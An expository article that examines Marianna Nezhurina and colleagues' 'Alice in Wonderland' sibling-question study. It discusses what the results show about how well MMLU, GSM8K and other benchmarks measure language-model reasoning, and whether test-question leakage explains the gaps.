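# Marianna Nezhurina's critique of standardized benchmarks as measures of language-model reasoning

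## The benchmarks and the sibling question used to test them

Developers and researchers compare language models largely by their scores on standardized benchmarks, which are fixed, public sets of questions with known answers. In June 2024 the machine-learning researcher Marianna Nezhurina and three co-authors argued that high scores on these tests overstate how well the models reason and generalize. They found that most of the high-scoring models they tested gave the wrong answer more than half the time to a one-line question about a girl's brothers and sisters.

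The original result appeared in the preprint *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024). *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) is a rewritten version for the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. It adds reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The same four people wrote both versions, and all belong to LAION, a non-profit organisation for open AI research, and to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Nezhurina found the original question, ran the first experiments and wrote much of the code for running and analysing them. Lucia Cipolina-Kun ran experiments and collected data. Mehdi Cherti arranged access to the models and also ran experiments. Jenia Jitsev led the project, ran a large share of the experiments,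 extended them to reasoning models and wrote the manuscript with the other three.

### What the benchmarks ask

Five benchmarks matter most to the argument. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. ARC, here the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has multiple-choice school science questions, and ARC-c is its harder part. HellaSwag tests common sense by giving the model the start of a short scene and asking it to pick the most plausible of four continuations. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

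Developers treat high scores on these tests as evidence of generalization, the ability to solve problems that were not in the training data. If the test questions are new to a model, its score estimates how well it will do on other new questions. If many of the questions are hard, a model that can answer them should have little trouble with easy ones. Scores also rose roughly as predicted by scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the scale of its training), which made this inference seem even safer.

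Nezhurina and her co-authors wanted a question so much easier than the benchmarks that no model with high scores should miss it. The difference in difficulty is clearest with MMLU and MATH. GSM8K is itself a grade-school test (a figure caption in both versions of the paper wrongly labels it graduate-level), so a model that passes it but fails the sibling question has had different results on two elementary tests.

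### The question and its variations

Nezhurina and her colleagues named the question the "Alice in Wonderland" (AIW) problem. In its template, Alice "has N brothers and she also has M sisters", and the model has to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, each brother has 7 sisters, because Alice is his sister too. Assuming all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. The usual mistake is to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

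Nezhurina and colleagues filled the template with four pairs of numbers, none above 7, to produce four variations:

| Variation | Brothers (N) | Sisters (M) | Named first | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | brothers | 2 |

Nezhurina and her colleagues assume that all four variations of the question pose the same problem at the same difficulty, so a model that can solve the problem in general should do about equally well on each. They measured this with the correct response rate, the share of repeated trials, from 0 to 1, in which the model gives the right answer. A large difference in that rate between variations, which they call a fluctuation, would suggest that the model fails to generalize, even if its average is respectable.

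Because the wording of instructions can greatly change a model's performance, Nezhurina and her colleagues paired each variation of the sibling question with three types of prompt. STANDARD is a plain instruction to solve the problem and give the answer in a fixed format. THINKING adds an instruction to think carefully and double-check the solution, and a near-identical version, THINKING v2, inserts the words "step by step". RESTRICTED allows only the answer as output, so the model cannot write out its working.

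Nezhurina and her colleagues ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, variation and prompt type, and 60 in the control experiments and in the GPT-4 example below. With n trials, the estimated rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most about 0.09 for 30 trials and 0.06 for 60. Random sampling error therefore cannot turn a true rate near 0 into a measured rate near 1.

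### How the models did

The paper's main example is the June 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its correct response rate was close to 0 on variation 3 and close to 1 on variation 4 under all three prompt types. Its average of 0.48 over the prompts that allow written working doesn't show this difference, because a model that got every variation right about half the time would have a similar average.

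Even so, 0.48 was one of the best results. The only other conventional models (those without the special training of reasoning models) to pass 0.4 were OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.589, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 0.507. Most scored well below 0.4. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B were close to 0, and Cohere's Command R+ gave no correct answers in several hundred trials. Fluctuations show up mainly in the better models, because a model that fails on every version of the question scores about the same each time.

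Some of the models' scores were worse than guessing. In a revision of the 2024 paper, Nezhurina and colleagues estimated that a model guessing a small number, say between 0 and 10, would be right about a tenth of the time. A rate of 0 over hundreds of trials looks more like a consistent error, and the charted answers support this. On variation 3, where the correct answer is 5, both GPT-4o and GPT-4 most often answered 4, the number of Alice's own sisters. Taking a majority vote over many attempts, a common remedy for unreliable responses, would therefore select the wrong answer. In one reply, Claude 3 Opus correctly stated that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but concluded that he had four and added that it had double-checked the reasoning and found no errors.

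### Control questions and further versions

A model might fail the question for a simple reason, such as trouble reading numbers or understanding the word "brother". To check this, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening statement about Alice's family and changed only what they asked about it. They called these control questions AIW Light and chose numbers that again made the correct answers 7, 3, 5 and 2.

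- **Family:** how many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N. The model has to recognise that Alice and her sister share the same brothers.
- **Siblings:** how many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which requires picking out the siblings and adding.
- **Total Girls:** how many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, as in the original question, and the model has to use the pronoun "she" to count Alice as a girl.

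Most models, including Command R+, scored close to 1 on all three, and the strong fluctuations largely disappeared. Nezhurina and her co-authors conclude that the models can parse the text, handle basic family relations, assign Alice the right sex and do the arithmetic. They think the models fail to recognise the same problem structure from one instance to the next.

The controls are not equally informative. A model can answer the Family question just by copying the stated number of brothers, and the same habit of copying produces the typical wrong answer to the original question. Total Girls is a much better control, since copying fails there and the model has to reach M + 1. But it doesn't test whether the model can switch to the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters. A sceptic could say that the models lack only this skill, which would be a narrower fault than a general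 failure to generalize. In the revised 2024 text, the authors reply that a missing skill should hurt all four variations equally, because all four need it. This is evidence against the skill being absent, but weaker evidence against it being present and unreliable, which is close to what they themselves conclude. NuminaMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, was an exception to the clean result because it fluctuated strongly on Total Girls too.

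They then wrote further versions to see whether the fluctuations were peculiar to one sentence:

- **AIW Ext** introduces Alice and Bob as sister and brother, gives the number of her sisters and of his brothers, and asks how many brothers Alice has.
- **AIW Friends** replaces siblings with male and female friends.
- **AIW+** is a harder question about the number of Alice's cousins, with aunts, uncles, nephews and nieces on both sides of the family.
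- **Colleague Circles**, also harder, describes two groups of colleagues with one member in common, Matilda, and asks how many female colleagues she has.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also fluctuated on AIW Ext and AIW Friends, and all three averaged below 0.2 on AIW+. The low AIW+ scores may partly reflect ambiguous wording. The problem mentions Alice's mother and then continues "She also has 1 sister", where "She" could mean Alice. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved AIW+ almost every time, so it is possible to work out the intended meaning.

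A similar, if strained, worry about the original question is that Alice could have half-siblings, in which case her brother's sisters need not be hers. AIW Friends removes this ambiguity by adding a sentence stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The fluctuations remained, so ambiguity is not a good explanation for them.

### Are the variations equally hard?

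The argument that models fail to generalize assumes that the four variations don't differ in any way that matters. In the 2026 paper, Nezhurina and colleagues describe them as the same problem with different numbers. As the table shows, the variations also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first, and a critic could object that this order, rather than the numbers, causes some of the fluctuations. The objection applies to the GPT-4 example, because variation 3 lists 4 sisters and then 1 brother, while variation 4 lists 4 brothers and then 1 sister. The order and the number of sisters change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

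Order probably doesn't explain all of the fluctuation, though. It stays fixed in AIW Ext, and the rates fluctuate there too. In Colleague Circles, only the number of Alice's female colleagues changes, yet OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini still went from above 0.9 on one variation to below 0.1 on another. An experiment in the revised 2024 text added the redundant statement that Alice is female. Average rates rose, but GPT-4o remained close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 and much lower on 1 and 3. Each of those pairs contains one variation that names brothers first and one that names sisters first, which also hints that order isn't the only cause.

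The pairs differ in the number of sisters, which is 2 and 1 where GPT-4o did well and 6 and 4 where it did badly. The GPT-4 and o3-mini results show the same pattern, with high correct-response rates for one sister and low rates for 4 or 6. Perhaps a family with one sister is easier to spell out person by person, in which case the variations would not be quite equal in difficulty. In another experiment, the researchers added 60 to every number, so that every variation had at least 61 sisters, and strong fluctuations persisted. Small families therefore can't account for all of the fluctuations.

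Even if this objection succeeded in showing that clause order or family size drives the fluctuations, it would only identify what the models are sensitive to. It would not make that sensitivity more reasonable, because the method of solution is the same whichever clause comes first and whether there is one sister or four, and a solver that had the method would be right either way.

The small number of variations is a harder problem to fix. Sixty trials on one sentence give a precise measure of how a model responds to that sentence, but little evidence of how it would respond to the thousands of others that could have been written. Nezhurina and her colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next word. This can exaggerate contrasts, because a model that only slightly favours 4 over 5 may answer 4 nearly every time. They report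 that the main pattern held at other settings. They acknowledge the lack of diversity in the problems as a key limitation and propose that future work generate problems automatically across more types.

Nezhurina and colleagues write that adults, "and arguably even children", can easily solve the problem, but they report no experiment with human participants. The claim is plausible for an adult who reads with care. A modest survey could settle whether hurried readers also forget to count Alice, and whether they do so more often in variation 3 than in variation 4. That would give the premise of equal difficulty a basis other than the authors' judgement.

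### From "breakdown" to "deficits"

The 2024 preprint of *Alice in Wonderland* originally had the phrase "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its title, describing state-of-the-art models. For a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, the subtitle was changed to refer to "Severe Generalization and Basic Reasoning Deficits". By 2026 the title referred only to detecting "generalization deficits", and the word "reasoning" appeared only in the name of a type of model. The claim in the abstract also narrowed, from "all" leading models in the earlier text to "most" of them in the journal version.

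The milder wording fits the results better than "complete" does. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on variation 4, and o1-preview had correct-response rates close to 1 on the original question, AIW Ext and AIW+, though it did less well on Colleague Circles. Nezhurina and colleagues had already stated in the revised 2024 text that they did not infer a total absence of reasoning, and in the journal version they describe it as present in the larger models but fragile. The conclusion of the 2026 paper still uses the phrase "striking breakdown".

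## The gap between benchmark scores and the sibling question

Nezhurina and colleagues compared the AIW results of 28 conventional models with their reported scores on standardized benchmarks. The table below shows ten of the 28, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-c | AIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
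| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Command R+ | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The AIW column averages over all four variations and all three prompt types, including the one that forbids showing working, so GPT-4o scores 0.65 here but 0.589 over the prompts that allow it.

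Some models scored far higher on standard benchmarks than on AIW. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 92% of GSM8K right but only about 1% of its attempts at AIW. From gaps like this, Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that a model's MMLU score does not predict whether it will fail on AIW, and that MMLU ranks the models wrongly. They also conclude, more broadly, that the benchmarks do not properly measure generalization and basic reasoning. The table supports some of these claims much better than others.

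### Predicting failure from an MMLU score

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across all 28 rows, MMLU and AIW have a Pearson correlation of 0.43, which is based on the scores themselves, and a Spearman correlation of 0.23, which is based only on the order of the models. GSM8K and AIW have a Pearson correlation of 0.32 across the 27 models that have both scores. MMLU and GSM8K correlate much more strongly with each other, at 0.90.

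Most of the weak relationship between MMLU and AIW comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, which are the top three models on both tests. No model with an MMLU score below 0.85 gets past 0.30 on AIW, so a very high MMLU score was of some use in predicting AIW performance, at least in this group. Without those three models, the correlations fall to 0.03 (Pearson) and −0.09 (Spearman). Eleven models have MMLU scores between 0.74 and 0.82, but their AIW rates run from 0.00 to 0.29, so MMLU was almost no use in predicting how those eleven would do on AIW.

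However, the low correlation partly reflects how hard AIW was for these models. Twenty of the 28 scored 0.05 or lower, including 14 that scored 0.01 or lower. When most scores are near zero, they can't show which of the failing models was closest to succeeding, and they will correlate poorly with any other benchmark, which limits what can be concluded about MMLU. The table does establish the surprising result that a model could score around 0.8 on MMLU and fail AIW nearly every time.

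### Ranking the models

Nezhurina and colleagues cite Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo as evidence that MMLU misranks models. All three score fairly close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on MMLU, but none scores above 0.10 on AIW. Llama 2 70B shows the opposite mismatch. It scores 0.30 on AIW, compared with 0.05 for its successor, Llama 3 70B, which is far ahead on MMLU and GSM8K.

In 330 of the possible pairs, the two models have different scores on both MMLU and AIW. The model with the higher MMLU score also scores higher on AIW in 195 of these pairs, or 59%. Without the pairs that include any of the top three models, the figure is 117 out of 252, or 46%, about what a coin toss would give.

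Many of those disagreements mean little, though. The difference between 0.00 and 0.01 is a handful of correct replies in several hundred trials. Llama 2 7B's score of 0.13 is also close to the rate expected from guessing (about 0.1), so it may be ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet only because its wrong answers are more scattered. Nezhurina and colleagues found that weaker models spread their answers over more numbers, while better ones mostly give M or M + 1. A model that always answers M scores 0, but it is arguably closer to solving the problem than a model that guesses.

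The sibling question and the benchmarks are also scored differently. Some low-scoring models reached the right number by accident, through several mistakes that cancelled out, and Nezhurina and colleagues reclassified these replies by hand. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but MMLU and GSM8K give credit for the final answer alone.

Only five of the 28 models clearly beat guessing: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o mini. Four of those five are also the top four on MMLU, so Llama 2 70B is the only clear exception at the top of the ranking. Showing that MMLU misranks models would require models whose AIW scores are further from zero.

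### Reasoning models

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on AIW Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles. They left out the original sibling question because it might have been in newer models' training data. They compared the AIW Friends results with scores on three harder benchmarks. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

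| Model | AIW Friends | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.588 | 0.715 | 0.973 | 0.798 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.537 | 0.652 | 0.945 | 0.700 |
| o1-mini | 0.529 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.636 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 0.150 | 0.490 | 0.891 | 0.417 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.107 | 0.491 | 0.928 | 0.555 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.070 | 0.537 | 0.900 | 0.690 |
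| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.003 | 0.621 | 0.943 | 0.726 |

The most striking comparison is between s1.1-32B and R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B. Both start from Qwen 2.5 32B, a conventional model made by Alibaba, and both learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from a larger DeepSeek model. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B scores higher on all three benchmarks, but it almost never solves AIW Friends, while s1.1-32B solves it about 70% of the time. Differences in base model or size can't explain this gap, which is far too large to be chance.

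s1.1-32B also beats DeepSeek-R1 on AIW Friends despite trailing it on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence. The averages cover only six variations, and the rates differ a lot from one variation to the next. If a model's six rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, its average has a standard error of 0.3/√6, or about 0.12, as an estimate of how it would do on new variations. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is 0.11.

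Benchmark scores still give some information about performance on AIW Friends. Of the five models that score at least 0.600 on GPQA-Diamond, all but R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B get above 0.5 on AIW Friends. The three that score lower on GPQA-Diamond get 0.15 or less. These are also the smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). MATH-500 separates the models much less well, because all eight score between 0.89 and 0.98 on it, and one of the three smallest beats s1.1-32B by almost four points. A single counterexample is enough to establish Nezhurina and colleagues' claim that high benchmark scores "do not guarantee" a high score on AIW Friends, but not to show that benchmark scores are uninformative.

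Averaged over AIW Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles, scores were between 0.3 and 0.6 for most of the 32B reasoning models, below 0.2 for the largest conventional models, and above 0.7 for o1-preview and o3-mini. So the special training helped a great deal, but large fluctuations remained. R1-Distilled-Llama-70B scored nearly 1 on two variations of AIW+ and below 0.4 on another. On Colleague Circles, o3-mini's scores ranged from above 0.9 to below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with a caption elsewhere in the same paper that describes its fluctuations as weak.

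o1-preview did best overall, though on Colleague Circles its rates ranged from just under 0.6 to just over 0.8. Nezhurina and colleagues take that range as evidence that even the strongest model they tested is not robust. With 30 trials per variation, however, a difference of 0.2 between two such rates is less than two standard errors, so chance could account for much of it. They also note that o1-preview's training data are secret, and that it may have seen similar problems.

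### What a benchmark score measures

In the 2024 version, Nezhurina and colleagues write that the claim that benchmarks reflect generalization and reasoning "cannot be upheld". In the 2026 version, they write that the discrepancy "refutes" the claim. Both statements rely on the assumption that a model that can solve hard problems should also be able to solve easy ones.

A standard model from the theory of testing makes this assumption precise. If a test-taker has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

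P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Under this formula, a question that is easier for one test-taker is easier for all of them. A model that gets 80% on a set of hard questions should do even better on an easy question. Claude 3 Sonnet's results don't fit this, so either ability is not a single quantity, or AIW is hard for language models even though it is easy for people. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the labels "elementary" and "graduate-level" describe difficulty for humans. It would make the failure less paradoxical, but it would not justify the usual reading of a benchmark score, because people who see a model pass graduate-level exams tend to assume that it can handle elementary questions.

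One objection is that MMLU has thousands of questions on many subjects, whereas AIW is one narrow template. A score of 0.79 means the model gets about a fifth of the questions wrong, and AIW might resemble the ones it misses. Nezhurina and colleagues reply that the fluctuations recur in their other templates, and that they aim to falsify a claim of strong, robust problem-solving, for which clear failures on simple problems are enough. Their reply is effective against a claim of robustness, but less so against the modest claim that a benchmark score estimates average performance on similar questions, which a single template can't refute.

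MMLU is broad, but each question appears in only one form, so a score of 0.8 could come from a model that reliably solves 80% of the types of problem or from one that can solve every type but fails on a fifth of the instances. Only repeated variations of the same problem can distinguish these cases. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, made small changes of this kind to existing benchmarks. A very small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scored 60 on MMLU, but its score ranged from 36 to 89 depending on the length of the answer options. They conclude that language models rely heavily on superficial cues. Because this result comes from MMLU itself, the narrowness of AIW can't explain it.

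Some evidence, however, supports GSM8K as a benchmark. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turns GSM8K problems into templates and varies them much as AIW does. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o's rate of correct answers varies by 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic, against 0.67 on AIW. Llama 3 8B averages above 0.69 on GSM-Symbolic and below 0.15 on AIW. The simplest reading is that these models can solve new instances of GSM8K-style problems, and that GSM8K scores are a fair guide to that ability. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect instead that the training data included GSM8K problems or close copies.

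#### Knowledge and general ability

The mismatch is as large on GSM8K as on MMLU, even though GSM8K needs little specialist knowledge. In the table, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.05 on AIW. This is a good answer to another objection, that MMLU largely tests knowledge and so shouldn't be expected to predict performance on a logic puzzle.

It is also unclear how well benchmarks separate knowledge from reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. For the knowledge and reasoning labels, they often don't. The researchers also used the formula above to try to predict which questions each model would get right. Estimating each model's ability separately for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark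 improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks improved them by 0.016, so the labels appear to make no practical difference.

The strongest point in the benchmarks' favour is that their scores tend to rise together. If MMLU and GSM8K correlate at 0.90 and AIW correlates with neither, AIW may be the faulty test. Psychologists reason this way when they check a new test against established ones. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability may drive performance across many benchmarks, and such an ability would be useful to measure.

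But agreement between tests doesn't show what they have in common. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format often agree more than benchmarks with the same label, although this was mostly due to tests that use another language model as the judge, which MMLU and GSM8K do not. Leaked questions could also raise scores on several well-known benchmarks at once. And a model could have a real general ability but lack the robustness that AIW tests for, so it might improve at most things and still fail when someone changes the numbers in a problem.

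#### Validity and the word "reasoning"

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) state the complaint more carefully in *Measuring what Matters*. They ask whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that a score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

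Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths, though they think contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied when people interpret the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". They also recommend adding reworded questions, because human exams seldom repeat a question in different words, while language models are sensitive to such changes. Their judgement of GSM8K fits the AIW evidence better than the word "refutes" does, since the benchmark can be a decent test of what it contains and still be a poor basis for claims about reasoning in general.

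The dispute is harder to settle because researchers don't agree on what reasoning is. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds the field's definitions unclear and would replace the word with "inference". He proposes measuring whether a model's behaviour is stable under changes that preserve the logic of a problem. One of his conditions is that whenever a conclusion y follows from a text x by a given rule, the model should produce y with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. On AIW, GPT-4 nearly meets this condition for variation 4 and violates it almost completely for variation 3. MMLU and GSM8K scores don't estimate δ for any particular rule, so by this definition they leave out something essential. Someone who defines reasoning as solving a good share of unfamiliar problems would find less wrong with them.

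### Newer models

The newest of the main models listed in the paper is o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. The tests also cover a few later models, such as OpenThoughts3-7B from mid-2025. Even that model was about a year and a half old by December 2026.

Later research suggests that the general problem persisted in newer models, at least for a while. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examines models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for good answers. Despite strong benchmark scores, these models struggled with counterfactual scenarios and with changes in the type or difficulty of problems. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the wider literature in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and report that significant failures persist "even in seemingly simple scenarios". Desai and colleagues found similar relationships between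 benchmarks in models released before and after October 2024.

None of this shows how a current model would do on AIW, and the paper's own results give reason not to extrapolate. GPT-4o mostly failed AIW+, but o1-preview, released only four months later, mastered it.

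## Leaked test questions as an explanation of the gap

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that models do better on benchmarks than on AIW partly because of contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. MMLU and GSM8K are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so copies can easily end up in the training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem.

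A simple formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a model can really solve a share a of the questions on a test, and has memorised the answers to a share c, spread evenly over those it can and can't solve. Its score is

s = a + c(1 − a).

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised a quarter of the answers will score 70%, but it would score only 60% on a new test of the same difficulty.

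Contamination can also be less direct, as when a developer trains a model on reworded test questions or synthetic imitations of them. At some point this becomes ordinary teaching, since students may well learn to solve exam problems by practising similar ones. The model should be judged on whether it can then solve new problems of the same kind.

### The two experiments

Nezhurina and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that month. In the first experiment, the new model scored close to 1 on all four variations of the original question and also did well on a version with Bob in Alice's place. But it did very badly on AIW Ext, the then-unpublished version that introduces Alice and Bob as sister and brother. The researchers hypothesise that the original question had leaked into Claude's training data.

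Nezhurina and her colleagues then simulated a leak using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to 0 on the original question. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on general instruction data mixed with examples generated from the AIW template, including the four test variations. Afterwards it scored close to 1 on most of the variations and did well on the Bob version, but it still failed AIW Ext. The original question gives both numbers for one child, while AIW Ext gives one number for Alice and the other for Bob, so a method learned from the original may not work on AIW Ext.

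The fine-tuning experiment shows that a leak could produce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pattern of results, but not that one did. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, before the question was public, and it also collapsed on AIW Ext despite being one of the best models on the original. So a Claude model could do much worse on AIW Ext without any leak, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have improved more on the original than on AIW Ext. The paper's main finding, that success depends heavily on details that shouldn't matter, makes such uneven improvement likely.

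The question had also been public for less than two months when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. That is late for it to have been included in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it could still have entered the data for a later stage of training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on AIW+, the harder question about cousins, also complicates the leak explanation. The model averaged close to 0.4, while Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all stayed below 0.2. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that exposure to AIW problems may have helped here too. But if practice on the sibling question helped with a long problem about cousins, it is odd that it didn't help with AIW Ext, which is much closer to the original. AIW+ itself could have leaked, although 0.4 would be a low score for a model that had memorised the answers.

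Neither experiment involved MMLU or GSM8K. Extending the results from four variations of one question to benchmarks with thousands of questions is an argument by analogy. The paper mostly presents it that way, calling leakage "one possible explanation", although the heading over the experiments, "Debunking strong function illusion", is worded less cautiously.

One of the paper's examples shows that a large gap can arise without leaked questions. In July 2024, NuminaMath-7B won an AI mathematics competition by solving 29 of 50 private olympiad-level problems, yet it scored close to 0 on AIW. Nezhurina and colleagues use this to rebut the claim that the model can do olympiad-level mathematics. But if the competition problems stayed private, leakage can't explain the model's score on them. More likely, specialised training taught it to solve many competition problems without teaching it to handle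 questions like AIW.

### When a model succeeds

Nezhurina and colleagues treat failures on AIW as evidence of a deficit. When a closed model (one whose training data are secret) succeeds, they caution that they can't rule out contamination. They say this about o1-preview and o3-mini, and about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on AIW+.

It is reasonable to doubt a model's successes more than its failures, because leaked answers can raise a model's score but can hardly lower it. However, if every success can be attributed to leaked answers, no result from a closed model could count against the claim that models generalize poorly. This is awkward for a paper that asks benchmark designers to follow the philosopher Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability, which requires a scientific claim to be open to refutation.

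A leak would also have to explain why two models that OpenAI released on the same day performed so differently on AIW+. o1-preview solved it almost every time, while o1-mini scored close to 0. If AIW+ had leaked into OpenAI's training data, o1-mini should probably have benefited too, unless the two models had different data. o1-mini's smaller size is a weak explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B readily learned the original question.

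Unpublished versions of a problem can settle such cases. If researchers write a new version after a model's release and test the released model on it, that model can't have trained on it. The new version might also be harder, so the comparison needs a second model that came out before either version was public. With P for a score on the published version and U for a score on the unpublished one, a rough estimate of the effect of a leak is

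(P − U for the suspected model) − (P − U for the older model).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to 1 on the original AIW problem and Claude 3 Opus scored about 0.5, but both did badly on AIW Ext. A leak of the original question could explain why Sonnet's lead of about 0.5 didn't carry over. Some or all of that lead could also be a real improvement that happened not to extend to AIW Ext. Testing both models on several unpublished versions would help to separate these explanations, since a leak should raise scores only on the published question and its close copies.

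Colleague Circles comes fairly close to such a test for o1-preview. Nezhurina and colleagues designed it after seeing how well o1-preview did on AIW+, so the version they had tested can't have trained on it. The model scored lower on Colleague Circles than on AIW+, perhaps because AIW+ had leaked or just because Colleague Circles is harder. Either way, memorised answers can't explain its success rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on Colleague Circles, so at least some of its ability was real.

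### GSM8K with new numbers

The leakage hypothesis also has to explain why models that fail AIW do well on varied GSM8K problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 instances of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination as one explanation. They also found that changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the drop from the original questions to the new sets was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the two models that Nezhurina and colleagues use for their comparison.

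Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leakage is why GPT-4o fluctuates so much less on GSM-Symbolic than on AIW (0.07 against 0.67), but the two figures aren't really comparable. The AIW figure compares single variations, while the GSM-Symbolic figure compares averages over 100 different questions, and averaging hides most of the fluctuation. If a model always solved the same half of each template's instances and always failed the rest, its score on a random set of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05. Most sets would then score between 0.4 and 0.6, even though scores on individual questions would swing from 0 to 1.

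GPT-4o's high average is better evidence that it handles these problems reliably. It scores about 0.95 on GSM8K and did about as well on the new instances. If it failed half the time on average on its unreliable templates, they could make up at most a tenth of the total, because a tenth would already account for its entire 5% error rate.

Having learned something like the solution method explains GPT-4o's results better than leaked answers do, because a memorised answer is no use once the numbers change. GPT-4o may have learned the method from GSM8K questions or imitations of them, but solving new instances of a familiar type is still a form of generalization.

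However, the method may be quite narrow. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant detail to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Accuracy generally didn't recover when the prompt included eight worked solutions of the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant detail. Models that depend on the usual form of a word problem could well fail in this way, whether or not they have seen the test.

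### New questions in the style of old benchmarks

Newly written problems are a stronger check for leakage than old problems with new numbers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. They kept this set, GSM1k, private and tried to match GSM8K's difficulty. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

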